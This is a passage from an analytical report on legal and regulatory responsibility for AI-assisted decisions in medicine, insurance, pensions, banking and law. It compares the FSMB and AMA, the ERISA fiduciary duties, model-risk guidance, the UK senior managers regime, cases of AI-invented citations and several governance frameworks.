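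If software meets all four criteria, its developer does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer, told Payne that Congress saw no need to regulate such software because physicians still made the decision, and state medical boards regulate physicians. But those boards have no power over software. The doctor is therefore the only party to the decision whom either regulator supervises, and the law assumes that the doctor can check the software.

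This assumption could also help a developer in court. If a doctor relied mainly on the software, the developer could argue that the doctor used it in a way it was never meant to be used. The patient might answer that the developer knew busy doctors would use it that way. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can really review the recommendations, and the results would help one side or the other.

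Doctors remain responsible for their decisions when an AI tool is regulated as a medical device, because the FDA does not judge how carefully a radiologist read a particular scan. Device status can give the hospital more information about the tool, but the AMA complained in 2024 that the labelling rules for devices were not designed to tell doctors what they need to know about AI.

### The medical boards and the AMA

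State medical boards license and discipline doctors. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), set out its position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which treats AI like any other medical tool and concludes that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Boards may adopt all, some or none of its advice.

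Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong*, reports that the AMA published a framework for dividing responsibility on 29 October 2026. The framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control.

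The two bodies differ on several practical points:

| | FSMB | AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for harm | The physician should be accountable for any harm from using AI | Whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm |
| An employer requires doctors to use the tool | The physician is still responsible | The organisation that requires it should be liable |
| Autonomous AI makes a wrong diagnosis | Boards regulate physicians, not tools | The developer must accept liability and carry insurance |
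| The patient's agreement | The physician should obtain consent before using AI in the patient's care | The physician should disclose AI that directly affects the decision, but disclosure is separate from informed consent |

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of responsibility. Medical boards decide whether a doctor may keep practising, but they cannot discipline a software company or order anyone to compensate a patient, so it makes sense for their federation, the FSMB, to concentrate on doctors. However, Kristi Kung, a health lawyer whom Payne interviewed, points out that the standard of care is central to both discipline and malpractice litigation. A lawyer could therefore use the FSMB's advice against a doctor in a malpractice trial.

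The AMA has sometimes overstated what it opposes. In May 2024 its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, said that the FSMB wanted physicians to be "solely liable", but the FSMB wrote "ultimately responsible", which allows others to be responsible too. Ehrenfeld also said that a new federal rule on discrimination by algorithms made the clinician alone liable, but the AMA's own report describes the rule as requiring "reasonable efforts" from physicians, hospitals, health systems and others.

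### Giving reasons for following or rejecting AI

The FSMB expects doctors to be able to explain why they followed an AI recommendation. A doctor who follows one without being able to give a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Doctors who depart from a recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the decision. The FSMB would allow systems too complex for humans to understand, but expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the system reached its output.

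The first part of this is sound, because a radiologist who writes "no bleed seen on any image, including the area the tool often misses" has given a reason that another radiologist can check. The requirement to interpret the tool is more doubtful. The radiologist can explain why the scan looks normal, but can often only guess why a neural network marked it as normal, so requiring an explanation of the network may reward doctors for inventing convincing stories.

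The FSMB also asks slightly more of doctors who disagree with the AI, since it specifically tells them to document their reasons. This could discourage disagreement, as Sterz and colleagues warned override reports could. A hospital could avoid the problem by asking for one sentence of explanation whether the doctor agrees or disagrees.

Doctors also have little chance to learn when a tool is unreliable. In the example of 1,000 head scans, the tool missed one bleed. A radiologist who reads 1,000 scans a year would encounter about one such miss a year and might never discover it. Twenty radiologists would encounter about 20, so their hospital could find a pattern that no single radiologist could see. The developer could learn even more from its other customers. This supports the AMA's view that responsibility should lie with those best placed to know a tool's weaknesses, at least for those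 that only show up across many patients. A radiologist who misses an obvious bleed is still responsible for that mistake.

### A liability shield or a fairer division

In November 2026 the AMA called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI tool they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim calls this a "liability shield". The AMA argues that the patient should bring a claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system that required the tool, rather than a malpractice claim against the physician. Its example is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to check.

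The case for protection is strong in that example because the doctor lacks the independent evidence that an overseer needs. It is weaker for a radiologist who has the images. Whether a careless radiologist would be protected depends on what "as intended" means. If the intended use of the scan-checking tool includes a careful reading by a radiologist, someone who only glanced at the images would get no protection. If it only means switching the tool on for the right kind of scan, the careless radiologist would be protected too.

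A doctor who took reasonable care already has a defence against a malpractice claim. New protection would spare such doctors the cost and strain of a lawsuit, but it would also excuse some doctors who did not take reasonable care, and critics have good reason to object to that.

The patient could also lose out, because a claim against the developer requires proof that the product was defective or the developer was at fault. This is harder to obtain than an expert's opinion that a radiologist misread a scan. The AMA would require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, but insurance only helps a patient who can win the claim. To protect doctors without harming patients, a legislature would have to make claims against developers easier first, or at least at the same time.

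Contracts between hospitals and vendors complicate the division further. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses, in which the hospital promises to cover the vendor's losses from legal claims. Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. The developer's share is $1.2 million, but if the clause covers the whole claim, the hospital must reimburse the developer. The hospital then bears the full $2 million however the court divides responsibility, and the developer has less reason to fix the tool.

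A buyer can instead ask the developer to indemnify it. The NSO slides describe a buyer's market for clinical AI and recommend bargaining for this protection and for information to monitor the tool. Small hospitals may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, which is an argument for limiting these clauses by law, as Colorado has done for discrimination claims.

### Insurers that deny care

Doctors at health insurers also use AI to help decide whether to pay for treatment. The AMA report describes two class actions from 2023 against UnitedHealthcare and Humana over nH Predict, a model that a UnitedHealth subsidiary produced. The plaintiffs allege that the model wrongly denied care to elderly and disabled patients, and that the insurers kept using it despite knowing that 90% of its denials were faulty. A court would need to examine carefully whether the 90% figure describes all denials or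 only those that patients contested.

The same report cites ProPublica's claim that tools at another insurer, Cigna, denied 300,000 claims in two months. Each claim was reviewed for an average of 1.2 seconds, compared with the loan officer's 96 seconds. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so at that speed a doctor's approval provides no independent medical judgement.

Responsibility is divided differently here than in the missed-bleed case. The insurer chooses the tool, sets the pace of review and saves money when its reviewers deny coverage. The patient's doctor may disagree with the denial but cannot override it. It would therefore be odd to hold the individual reviewer mainly responsible, unless that reviewer signed denials without looking at them.

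The AMA wants a person to examine the patient's records before any denial, and it wants reviewers who have no incentive to refuse care. In June 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*, it also opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review. California had already passed SB 1120, which governs when health plans may use AI to support decisions about medical necessity. In December 2024, the AMA's *AI state advocacy policy priorities* described it as the only state law of its kind. Requiring a doctor's review will achieve little if the doctor can complete it in a second, so such laws need a way to check how long reviewers take and which records they open.

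### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot program in Utah removes the doctor's approval in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and then moves to checking a weekly sample.

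The decision for patient 50 is AI-assisted, because a doctor sees the recommendation and can reject it. By patient 300, the doctor can only correct a prescription that the AI has already issued. A doctor may never look at patient 700's prescription. If the treatment harms that patient, the relevant questions are whether the company's system was safe enough, whether the state set sensible conditions, and whether the physician who checks the samples noticed any pattern of errors, rather than whether a doctor was right to follow the AI.

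The early stages can reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. Suppose the system chooses an unsuitable treatment for one patient in 100, and the physician recognises every such error. There is a 37% chance that the error will not occur in the first 100 patients. That chance falls below 1% for the first 500, so the second stage is valuable. But if the error affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it will not occur in the first 500.

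The physician must then rely mainly on the weekly sample to find errors. If the physician checks 20 of every 200 prescriptions at random, nine out of ten errors will, on average, fall outside the sample. That may be acceptable for mild skin treatments, since most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. It would be much less acceptable for a drug that can cause serious harm at the wrong dose.

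AMA policy would not allow the later stages. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA wants AI tools, including those for prescribing, to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. In an op-ed responding to an earlier Utah prescribing pilot, AMA chief executive John Whyte wrote that patients must be able to trust that such technologies are "subject to meaningful oversight" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

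Having a physician approve every prescription is one form of oversight, and the evidence on human review does not show that it is always the best one. Utah could learn more by comparing the error rates at each stage, including errors that physicians introduced by changing correct prescriptions. If approval in the first stage prevented few errors, the case for keeping it would be weak. Without that approval, the company would have a stronger duty to monitor its system and compensate the patients it harms, because no doctor would have made the decision.

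## Fiduciary and financial responsibility

The trustee in the pension-loss case owes the fund's members duties of loyalty and care. If the fund belongs to a private employer in the United States, both duties come from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). A trustee who breaches either duty must personally repay the fund for any resulting losses.

### Loyalty and prudence

Loyalty means acting "solely in the interest" of the members and their beneficiaries. A trustee who buys a company's bonds as a favour to a friend who runs it is disloyal even if the bonds do well. Prudence means acting competently. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Scrutinize ERISA Fiduciary Process* (2026) explains that ERISA requires the "care, skill, prudence, and diligence" of a knowledgeable person in a similar enterprise. A federal appeals court wrote in *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983) that "a pure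 heart and an empty head are not enough", so good intentions do not excuse a trustee who fails to meet this standard.

Courts judge prudence mainly by how a trustee reached the decision, because a sensible investment can still lose money. Suppose a trustee moves $50 million from government bonds paying 4% to corporate bonds paying 6%, and an AI system predicts that 1.5% of the corporate bonds will default. Before defaults, the switch earns an extra $1 million a year. If a bond loses 60% of its value when it defaults, the predicted defaults would cost the fund $450,000 and leave it $550,000 ahead. If 6% default, the fund would lose $1.8 million and end up $800,000 behind. The switch pays off as long as fewer than about 3.3% default. Whatever happens, the trustee should be able to explain why the 1.5% forecast looked reasonable at the time.

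The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model trust law that most US states have adopted, rules out judging trustees' decisions by hindsight. It does so because trustees judged by results would avoid anything that might fall in value, which would lower members' returns.

In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that fiduciaries must keep monitoring a plan's investments after buying them and remove imprudent ones. A trustee who studied corporate bonds carefully before buying them in January could still breach this duty by ignoring the first defaults in June.

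Bloomberg Government suggests that a fiduciary's most important asset may be "the binder of committee minutes". Minutes help a fiduciary defend against a lawsuit, but they are only evidence that the committee thought about a decision. A committee can now have a chatbot write a long, careful-looking record of a decision it barely discussed, so courts may start to give minutes less weight.

A bad process also doesn't always lead to a payout. R.J. Reynolds, the tobacco company, removed Nabisco shares from its retirement plan in 2000 after very little analysis, and the shares then rose sharply. In *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014), an appeals court found the process imprudent and required the company to prove that a prudent fiduciary would have made the same decision. The company eventually proved it and owed nothing. A trustee who approved the AI's recommendation without reading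 it might also owe nothing if a careful trustee would have bought the same bonds. The members could still ask a court to remove the trustee.

### Advice, delegation and tools

Trustees have always relied on other people and on equipment, and the law treats these kinds of reliance differently:

| | Taking advice | Delegating | Using a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An analyst recommends bonds | An investment firm buys bonds for the fund | A spreadsheet calculates yields |
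| Who decides | The trustee | The firm | The trustee |
| What the trustee must do | Check the adviser and the reasoning | Choose the firm carefully and monitor it | Use the tool competently and check the result |
| Who else may be liable | The adviser | The firm | Perhaps the supplier, depending on the contract |

The pension fund's AI system recommends a purchase and gives reasons, as an adviser would, but legally it is closer to a spreadsheet because it has no legal duties to the members and nobody can sue it. The trustee may find its recommendation as persuasive as professional advice, but no professional is accountable for it. The software company could count as an adviser if it gave the fund regular, individualised advice for a fee, but a company that only licenses software will probably state in the contract that it does not give such advice.

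*Howard v. Shay* (1996), another appeals court decision, set out what ERISA fiduciaries must do before relying on an expert. They must investigate the expert's qualifications, provide complete and accurate information, and make sure relying on the advice is reasonably justified. These steps also work fairly well for AI. The trustee can look at how the system performed in past markets, including ones with many defaults, instead of at qualifications. Complete information would include the fund's need for cash to pay next year's pensions, which would not be built into a general bond model.

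The third step is harder. A trustee can ask a human analyst what would change their mind and notice if the answer is evasive. A chatbot will also answer, but its answer may sound plausible and have little to do with how it produced the recommendation. A better test is to change an assumption, such as the state of the economy, and see whether the recommendation changes sensibly.

If the fund let the system trade by itself, this would resemble delegation, except that no agent would have accepted the job. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee who delegates with proper care is not liable for the agent's decisions, and the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care. Software cannot take on that duty, so the trustee would probably remain responsible for the trades.

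### What the trustee must know and record

An employee-benefits lawyer quoted by PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, sees "no blanket prohibition on using AI" under ERISA, although other lawyers warn there that relying on it too much could breach fiduciary duties. Foley & Lardner's *Michael Abbott and Aaron Tantleff Discuss Fiduciary Diligence on AI* quotes Abbott, a lawyer at the firm, as saying that "just relying on an AI-generated output" probably won't satisfy ERISA. These are lawyers' predictions rather than rulings, but they follow closely from how courts treat reliance on human advice.

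According to Bloomberg Government's *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?*, courts judge retirement plan committees on whether they can explain what a tool does, what risks it brings and why using it was prudent. The trustee does not have to understand every calculation in a neural network, just as nobody expects a trustee to follow every step of an actuary's work. The law firm Jackson Lewis advises committees to validate outputs regularly and avoid relying uncritically on systems whose workings they cannot see. For a bond purchase, the trustee should at least know what data the system uses, which market conditions its developer tested it in, and how the developer makes money.

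The fund should settle some of this before anyone sees a recommendation. Foley & Lardner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and 401(k) Plan Fiduciary Implications* (2024) suggests a formal evaluation of AI's impact on the plan, including how it selects investments. After that, a useful record of the $50 million purchase might contain:

- the recommendation, the date and the version of the system;
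- what the trustee told the system about the fund's needs;
- the forecast default rate, and the 3.3% at which the purchase stops paying;
- what the trustee checked without using the system, and whom the trustee consulted;
- the reasons for approving the purchase, and what would lead the fund to sell.

This record could also help the members sue, for instance if it showed that the forecast was based on data from ten years without a recession and that nobody asked about this. But a trustee with no record would have little evidence to defend themselves with.

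Avoiding AI may eventually carry legal risk. 401kTV's *AI Is Changing Retirement Plans And Fiduciary Risk Is Evolving With It* cites a view among benefits lawyers that AI makes fiduciaries more able to test the advice they receive and raises the expectation that they will. If a cheap program could have found an obvious error in an analyst's report, members might ask why the trustee didn't use it. A fund could therefore use AI most safely as a second check on human advice, where a wrong output usually wastes only the time spent investigating it.

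### Appointing an investment manager

A trustee who doesn't want to choose bonds can have the fund appoint an investment manager. ERISA requires the manager to be a bank, an insurance company or a registered investment adviser, and to acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. Trustees are then generally not liable for the manager's decisions, unless they knowingly take part in a breach. Whoever appoints the manager must still choose it prudently and review its performance.

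An AI system cannot meet these conditions, but a firm that uses one can. Suppose the pension fund had appointed a registered firm as its manager, and the firm had used the same system, bought the same bonds and lost the same $800,000. The members' main claim would then be against the firm. Because the fund licensed the software itself and the trustee approved the purchase, their main claim is against the trustee. For a small board with no bond specialist, making another fiduciary responsible for the purchases may be worth a higher fee.

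English law is similar. Under the Pensions Act 1995, pension trustees can delegate investment decisions to a fund manager and are not responsible for the manager's acts if they took reasonable steps to check that the manager had suitable knowledge and experience and was working competently. When they choose investments themselves, they must normally obtain and consider advice from someone they reasonably believe to be qualified, and a chatbot's output would be a poor substitute.

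### Conflicts of interest built into the tool

Suppose the software company also earns commission when its customers buy certain corporate bonds, and has tuned the system to favour them. A trustee who knows this and approves the purchase for a share of the commission is clearly disloyal. One who doesn't know and gains nothing is not disloyal in the ordinary sense, but a prudent trustee would have asked how the company makes money.

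Fiduciaries can follow a careful process and still be disloyal. In a class action over American Airlines' retirement plans, a federal court in Texas ruled in 2025 that the fiduciaries had been prudent but had breached their duty of loyalty by letting other interests, including their investment manager's environmental and social goals, influence the plans. According to the National Law Review, a major factor was that the employer's chief financial officer also oversaw the plans' investment managers. The court later awarded no damages because the members had not proved a loss. Similarly, a fund could test an AI system thoroughly and still serve someone else's interests if it chose the system to please the employer's business partner.

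ERISA also restricts transactions between a plan and companies that already serve it, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for necessary services at a reasonable price. This rule could apply if a record-keeping company also sells the plan an AI adviser. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plan members can sue over such a transaction without first explaining why no exemption applies. The fund should therefore document why it needed the system and why the price was reasonable.

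In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that would have required investment advisers and brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts in predictive technology that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Firms objected that the rule defined the technology so broadly that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

Advisers' and brokers' general duties still apply when they use AI. An adviser is a fiduciary, and a broker recommending an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules, including the rule on supervising a firm's business, are technologically neutral and cover generative AI. A broker therefore cannot defend an unsuitable recommendation by showing that a chatbot wrote it.

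The SEC has also penalised an adviser for controlling its models poorly, without needing to show that any single trade was unreasonable. In January 2025, two affiliated firms at the hedge-fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. According to the SEC, employees had recognised by 2019 that too many people could change the values that controlled the firm's investment models, but the firm did not fix the problem until 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes that caused some client funds to earn about $165 million less than they otherwise would have. Two Sigma repaid the funds.

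### Company directors and their experts

Company directors get more explicit protection than pension trustees when they rely on experts. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs many of the largest US companies, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on information from "any other person", if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and if the company selected the person with reasonable care.

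An AI system almost certainly does not qualify as a person, because Delaware's general definition of the word covers individuals and organisations such as companies and partnerships, not software. The requirement of professional competence also makes little sense for an AI system, because no profession has admitted it or can expel it.

Directors can still rely on AI indirectly. If the chief financial officer uses AI to value a takeover target and presents the result, the board is relying on an officer's report, which the statute covers. A director who got the same valuation by asking a chatbot during the meeting would probably not be protected for relying on it. This difference in treatment is reasonable if the officer checked the valuation, because the board is then also relying on a competent person's judgement, but it makes very little sense if the officer only pasted the output into a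 slide.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to defeat this protection, such as showing that the directors did not really rely on the expert, or that they missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent. Directors who knew that the officer had never checked an AI valuation would have trouble claiming that they relied on it in good faith.

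### Model risk in banks

Banks dealt with a version of this problem long before chatbots, because they use statistical models to set prices, detect fraud and score borrowers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on "model risk", meaning the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, became the standard reference for US banks.

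The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old one's main ideas.

**Validation** means checking whether a model works as expected and where its limits are. Reviewers examine the design, compare the model's forecasts with what happened, and keep monitoring the model in use. Suppose a bank's scoring model predicts that 60 of 2,000 approved borrowers (3%) will default. If 100 default, and the defaults are independent of each other, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewers would then ask whether the economy has changed or the model was wrong from the start.

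**Ownership** means the bank names who is responsible for each stage, from development to monitoring. The agencies warn about conflicts of interest here, because a team whose bonus depends on launching models quickly is poorly placed to judge whether they are ready.

The most distinctive idea is **effective challenge**, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Researchers say human overseers need similar qualities, but here the requirements apply to people who question the model itself. A junior analyst who finds a serious error but cannot get a meeting with the head of lending has expertise and independence but lacks standing.

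When a bank buys a model, the supplier may refuse to disclose the model's code or data. The agencies still expect the bank to validate the model, and recommend that it learn about the model's design and performance and compare the results with real outcomes. A pension fund could sensibly do the same with its bond system.

In other respects, the 2026 guidance is weaker and narrower than its predecessor. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, it is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes simple spreadsheets and fixed rules, whereas the 2011 text had no size threshold and did not expressly exclude such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Failure to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors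 can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The agencies describe them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. The guidance applies to a neural network that scores loan applicants but not to a chatbot that summarises their files. If the summary leaves out a steady second income and the loan officer refuses the loan, the error came from a tool the guidance does not cover. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers must now resolve many of the concerns about AI agents themselves.

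The agencies promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, but apparently had not issued it by early December. Meanwhile, supervisors have been asking individual banks about their AI use, as The Financial Express reported in June in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

The OCC's framework for examiners, published on 4 November 2026, partly fills the gap because it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This sensibly corrects the April guidance, which excludes software that follows fixed rules.

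According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), under the OCC's framework boards and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. The framework describes human monitoring as requiring authority and a "practical ability to intervene". An examiner can ask who owns a chatbot, but because the framework sets no expectations for banks, a bank breaks no rule simply by having no answer. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

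Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook may affect more banks than the federal guidance does.

### Senior managers in Britain

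US bank guidance recommends naming the people responsible for a model. British law goes further by making named people answer to a regulator. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

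A regulator has already used the regime against a manager who relied too much on a technology supplier. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly, which included checking the supplier's assurance that it was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figures without testing them would be in a similar position.

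This means the executive who set the pace can also be responsible for the 300 scores the loan officer signs off each day. Regulators could ask the head of lending personally why 96 seconds per application seemed enough.

It may not be obvious which executive is responsible for a firm's use of AI, because many people may be involved, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The head of lending might choose a scoring system, the technology chief install it and the chief risk officer approve it. Unless their statements of responsibilities specify who must notice when the scores go wrong, each could reasonably claim to have relied on the other two.

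The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published its inquiry report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee criticised regulators' "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. The request is reasonable because a manager cannot plan "reasonable steps" without some idea of how much knowledge the regulator will expect.

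In its April reply, the FCA relied on a 2024 update that explains how existing rules apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA also pointed to the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that it started in January and published in July.

The FCA's Mills Review found the regulatory regime robust where AI supports human decisions. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review was less confident about more autonomous systems because they are less transparent. It is still unclear how the duty to take reasonable steps applies to senior managers, according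 to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

Decision support is harder to separate from autonomous AI than this suggests. As in the SCHUFA case, a score can determine the outcome even when a person signs every file, so a bank could already have the problems the review expects from autonomous AI. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026 (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). Examples of how many overrides a manager should expect, and what to do when there are none, would be particularly useful.

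### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have had little opportunity to decide whether a trustee can blame an AI system, but they have repeatedly rejected that excuse from lawyers. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York. Steven Schwartz, one of the claimant's lawyers, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca did not check the decisions before signing the filing that cited them. When the airline and the judge could not find the cases, the lawyers initially stood by them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

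The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. LoDuca was therefore responsible for the filing he signed, even though he had never used ChatGPT for the case and had trusted a colleague of many years.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the court applied the same reasoning to a tool that a law firm had provided to its own staff. Eight of the nine cases cited in one filing did not exist. The court fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing and they had not read it. Later in 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers, and instead publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from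 the case.

These cases are easier than the trustee's because a lawyer can confirm in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, while nobody can look up next year's default rate. The rulings are therefore strong evidence that a professional cannot delegate the duty to check an output, but they offer little help in deciding how much checking is enough when the answer is uncertain.

The American Bar Association addressed that question in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since the states set the binding rules for lawyers. It advises lawyers to understand the abilities and limits of the tool they use, and to decide how much of its output to verify based on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on similar contracts may need to check less of its next summary than one who is using it for the first time. The opinion also says that law firm managers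 should set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the information it needs to draft a document can also charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A lawyer who bills by the hour is therefore paid for careful checking, unlike a loan officer whose bank counts completed files.

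## What the frameworks leave uncovered in the human decision

The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* examined one filing and asked who had checked it. An auditor who certifies a bank's AI management system has no such duty towards any particular loan refusal. This difference supports a broader criticism: AI frameworks govern systems and organisations but not the human decision. The argument runs as follows:

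1. Frameworks examine an AI system, or the process by which an organisation manages it.
2. An organisation can therefore show that it conforms without anyone examining a decision.
3. A conforming organisation can therefore make systematically bad AI-assisted decisions.

### How far the argument holds

The first premise is too broad. The controls on AI use in ISO/IEC 42001 cover how staff work with a system, and the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent overseers. According to Unified Compliance, a database of compliance rules, ISO/IEC 38507 also advises an organisation's governing body to monitor the types of decision and output that automated systems generate. A bank's board that followed this advice would learn how many applicants the scoring system marks down, but it might not learn how often loan officers simply agree with it, because the advice concerns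 what the system produces.

These provisions cover the conditions in which people decide, such as their training and authority, but leave most of the detail to the organisation. In *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues found a similar gap in 18 frameworks and studies. The documents rarely assign ownership of key decisions, such as whether to suspend a system, and do not specify what evidence the decision-maker should demand. The analysis sorts staff into leaders, engineers, and operators or system administrators, so it has no obvious place for a loan officer who only reads the system's score.

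The second premise is harder to dispute, since the hospital in the missed-bleed case could pass its audit without anyone re-reading the scan. Defenders of the frameworks can reply that this is a sensible division of labour, because courts and professional bodies already examine individual decisions.

That reply works fairly well for doctors and trustees. It works less well for loan officers, recruiters and benefits clerks, most of whom don't belong to a professional body that could discipline them. Legal scrutiny also tends to begin with a complaint about one decision, which makes patterns hard to see. Suppose a benefits office using an AI system refuses 2,000 applicants a year, and 160 of the refusals are wrong. If one in 20 of those 160 people appeals, the tribunal hears eight cases, and each can look like an isolated mistake. Re-examining a random sample of 200 refusals would, on average,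 reveal about 16 wrong ones.

Organisations that conform to the frameworks can still decide badly, though nobody has good data on how often they do. The same criticism applies to any management standard, since a factory with a certified quality system can still make poor chairs. But a bad decision is usually harder to notice than a bad chair, because a refused applicant often cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

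### Nine instruments and five questions

The table below compares nine instruments. Two are written for public officials: the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page form for state agencies. "Joint performance" means how accurately the person and the AI system decide together.

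| Instrument | Names who decides? | Requires competence? | Requires recorded reasons? | Requires a test of joint performance? | Gives the affected person a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, the organisation defines roles | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Asks the organisation to define roles | Asks for a process to ensure it | No | No | Asks for a way to appeal, but creates no right |
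| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer assigns overseers | Yes | No | No | An explanation of some decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, for the person who intervenes | No | No | Human intervention and a chance to contest some automated decisions |
| Colorado's new law | No | Yes, for reviewers | An explanation after an adverse outcome | No | Correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
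| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat directive | A senior official answers for the system | Training at the higher impact levels | An explanation of refusals at the higher levels | No, but departments monitor outcomes | Information about existing remedies |
| State of Oregon form | Yes, the reviewer and final approver | No | No | No | No |
| US medical liability and discipline | Yes, the doctor | Yes | Medical boards' federation advises it | No | Compensation for negligent injury |
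| ERISA (US private pensions) | Yes, the fiduciary | Yes | No, but courts examine the process | No | Repayment of the fund's losses |

None of the nine instruments requires a test of how well the human and the AI perform together. NIST comes closest, because under its framework an organisation that counts human review as a control should check whether it works. An instrument could therefore meet the other four conditions and still leave decisions worse than the AI's own. A named, trained officer who records reasons and faces appeals may still introduce more errors than they correct.

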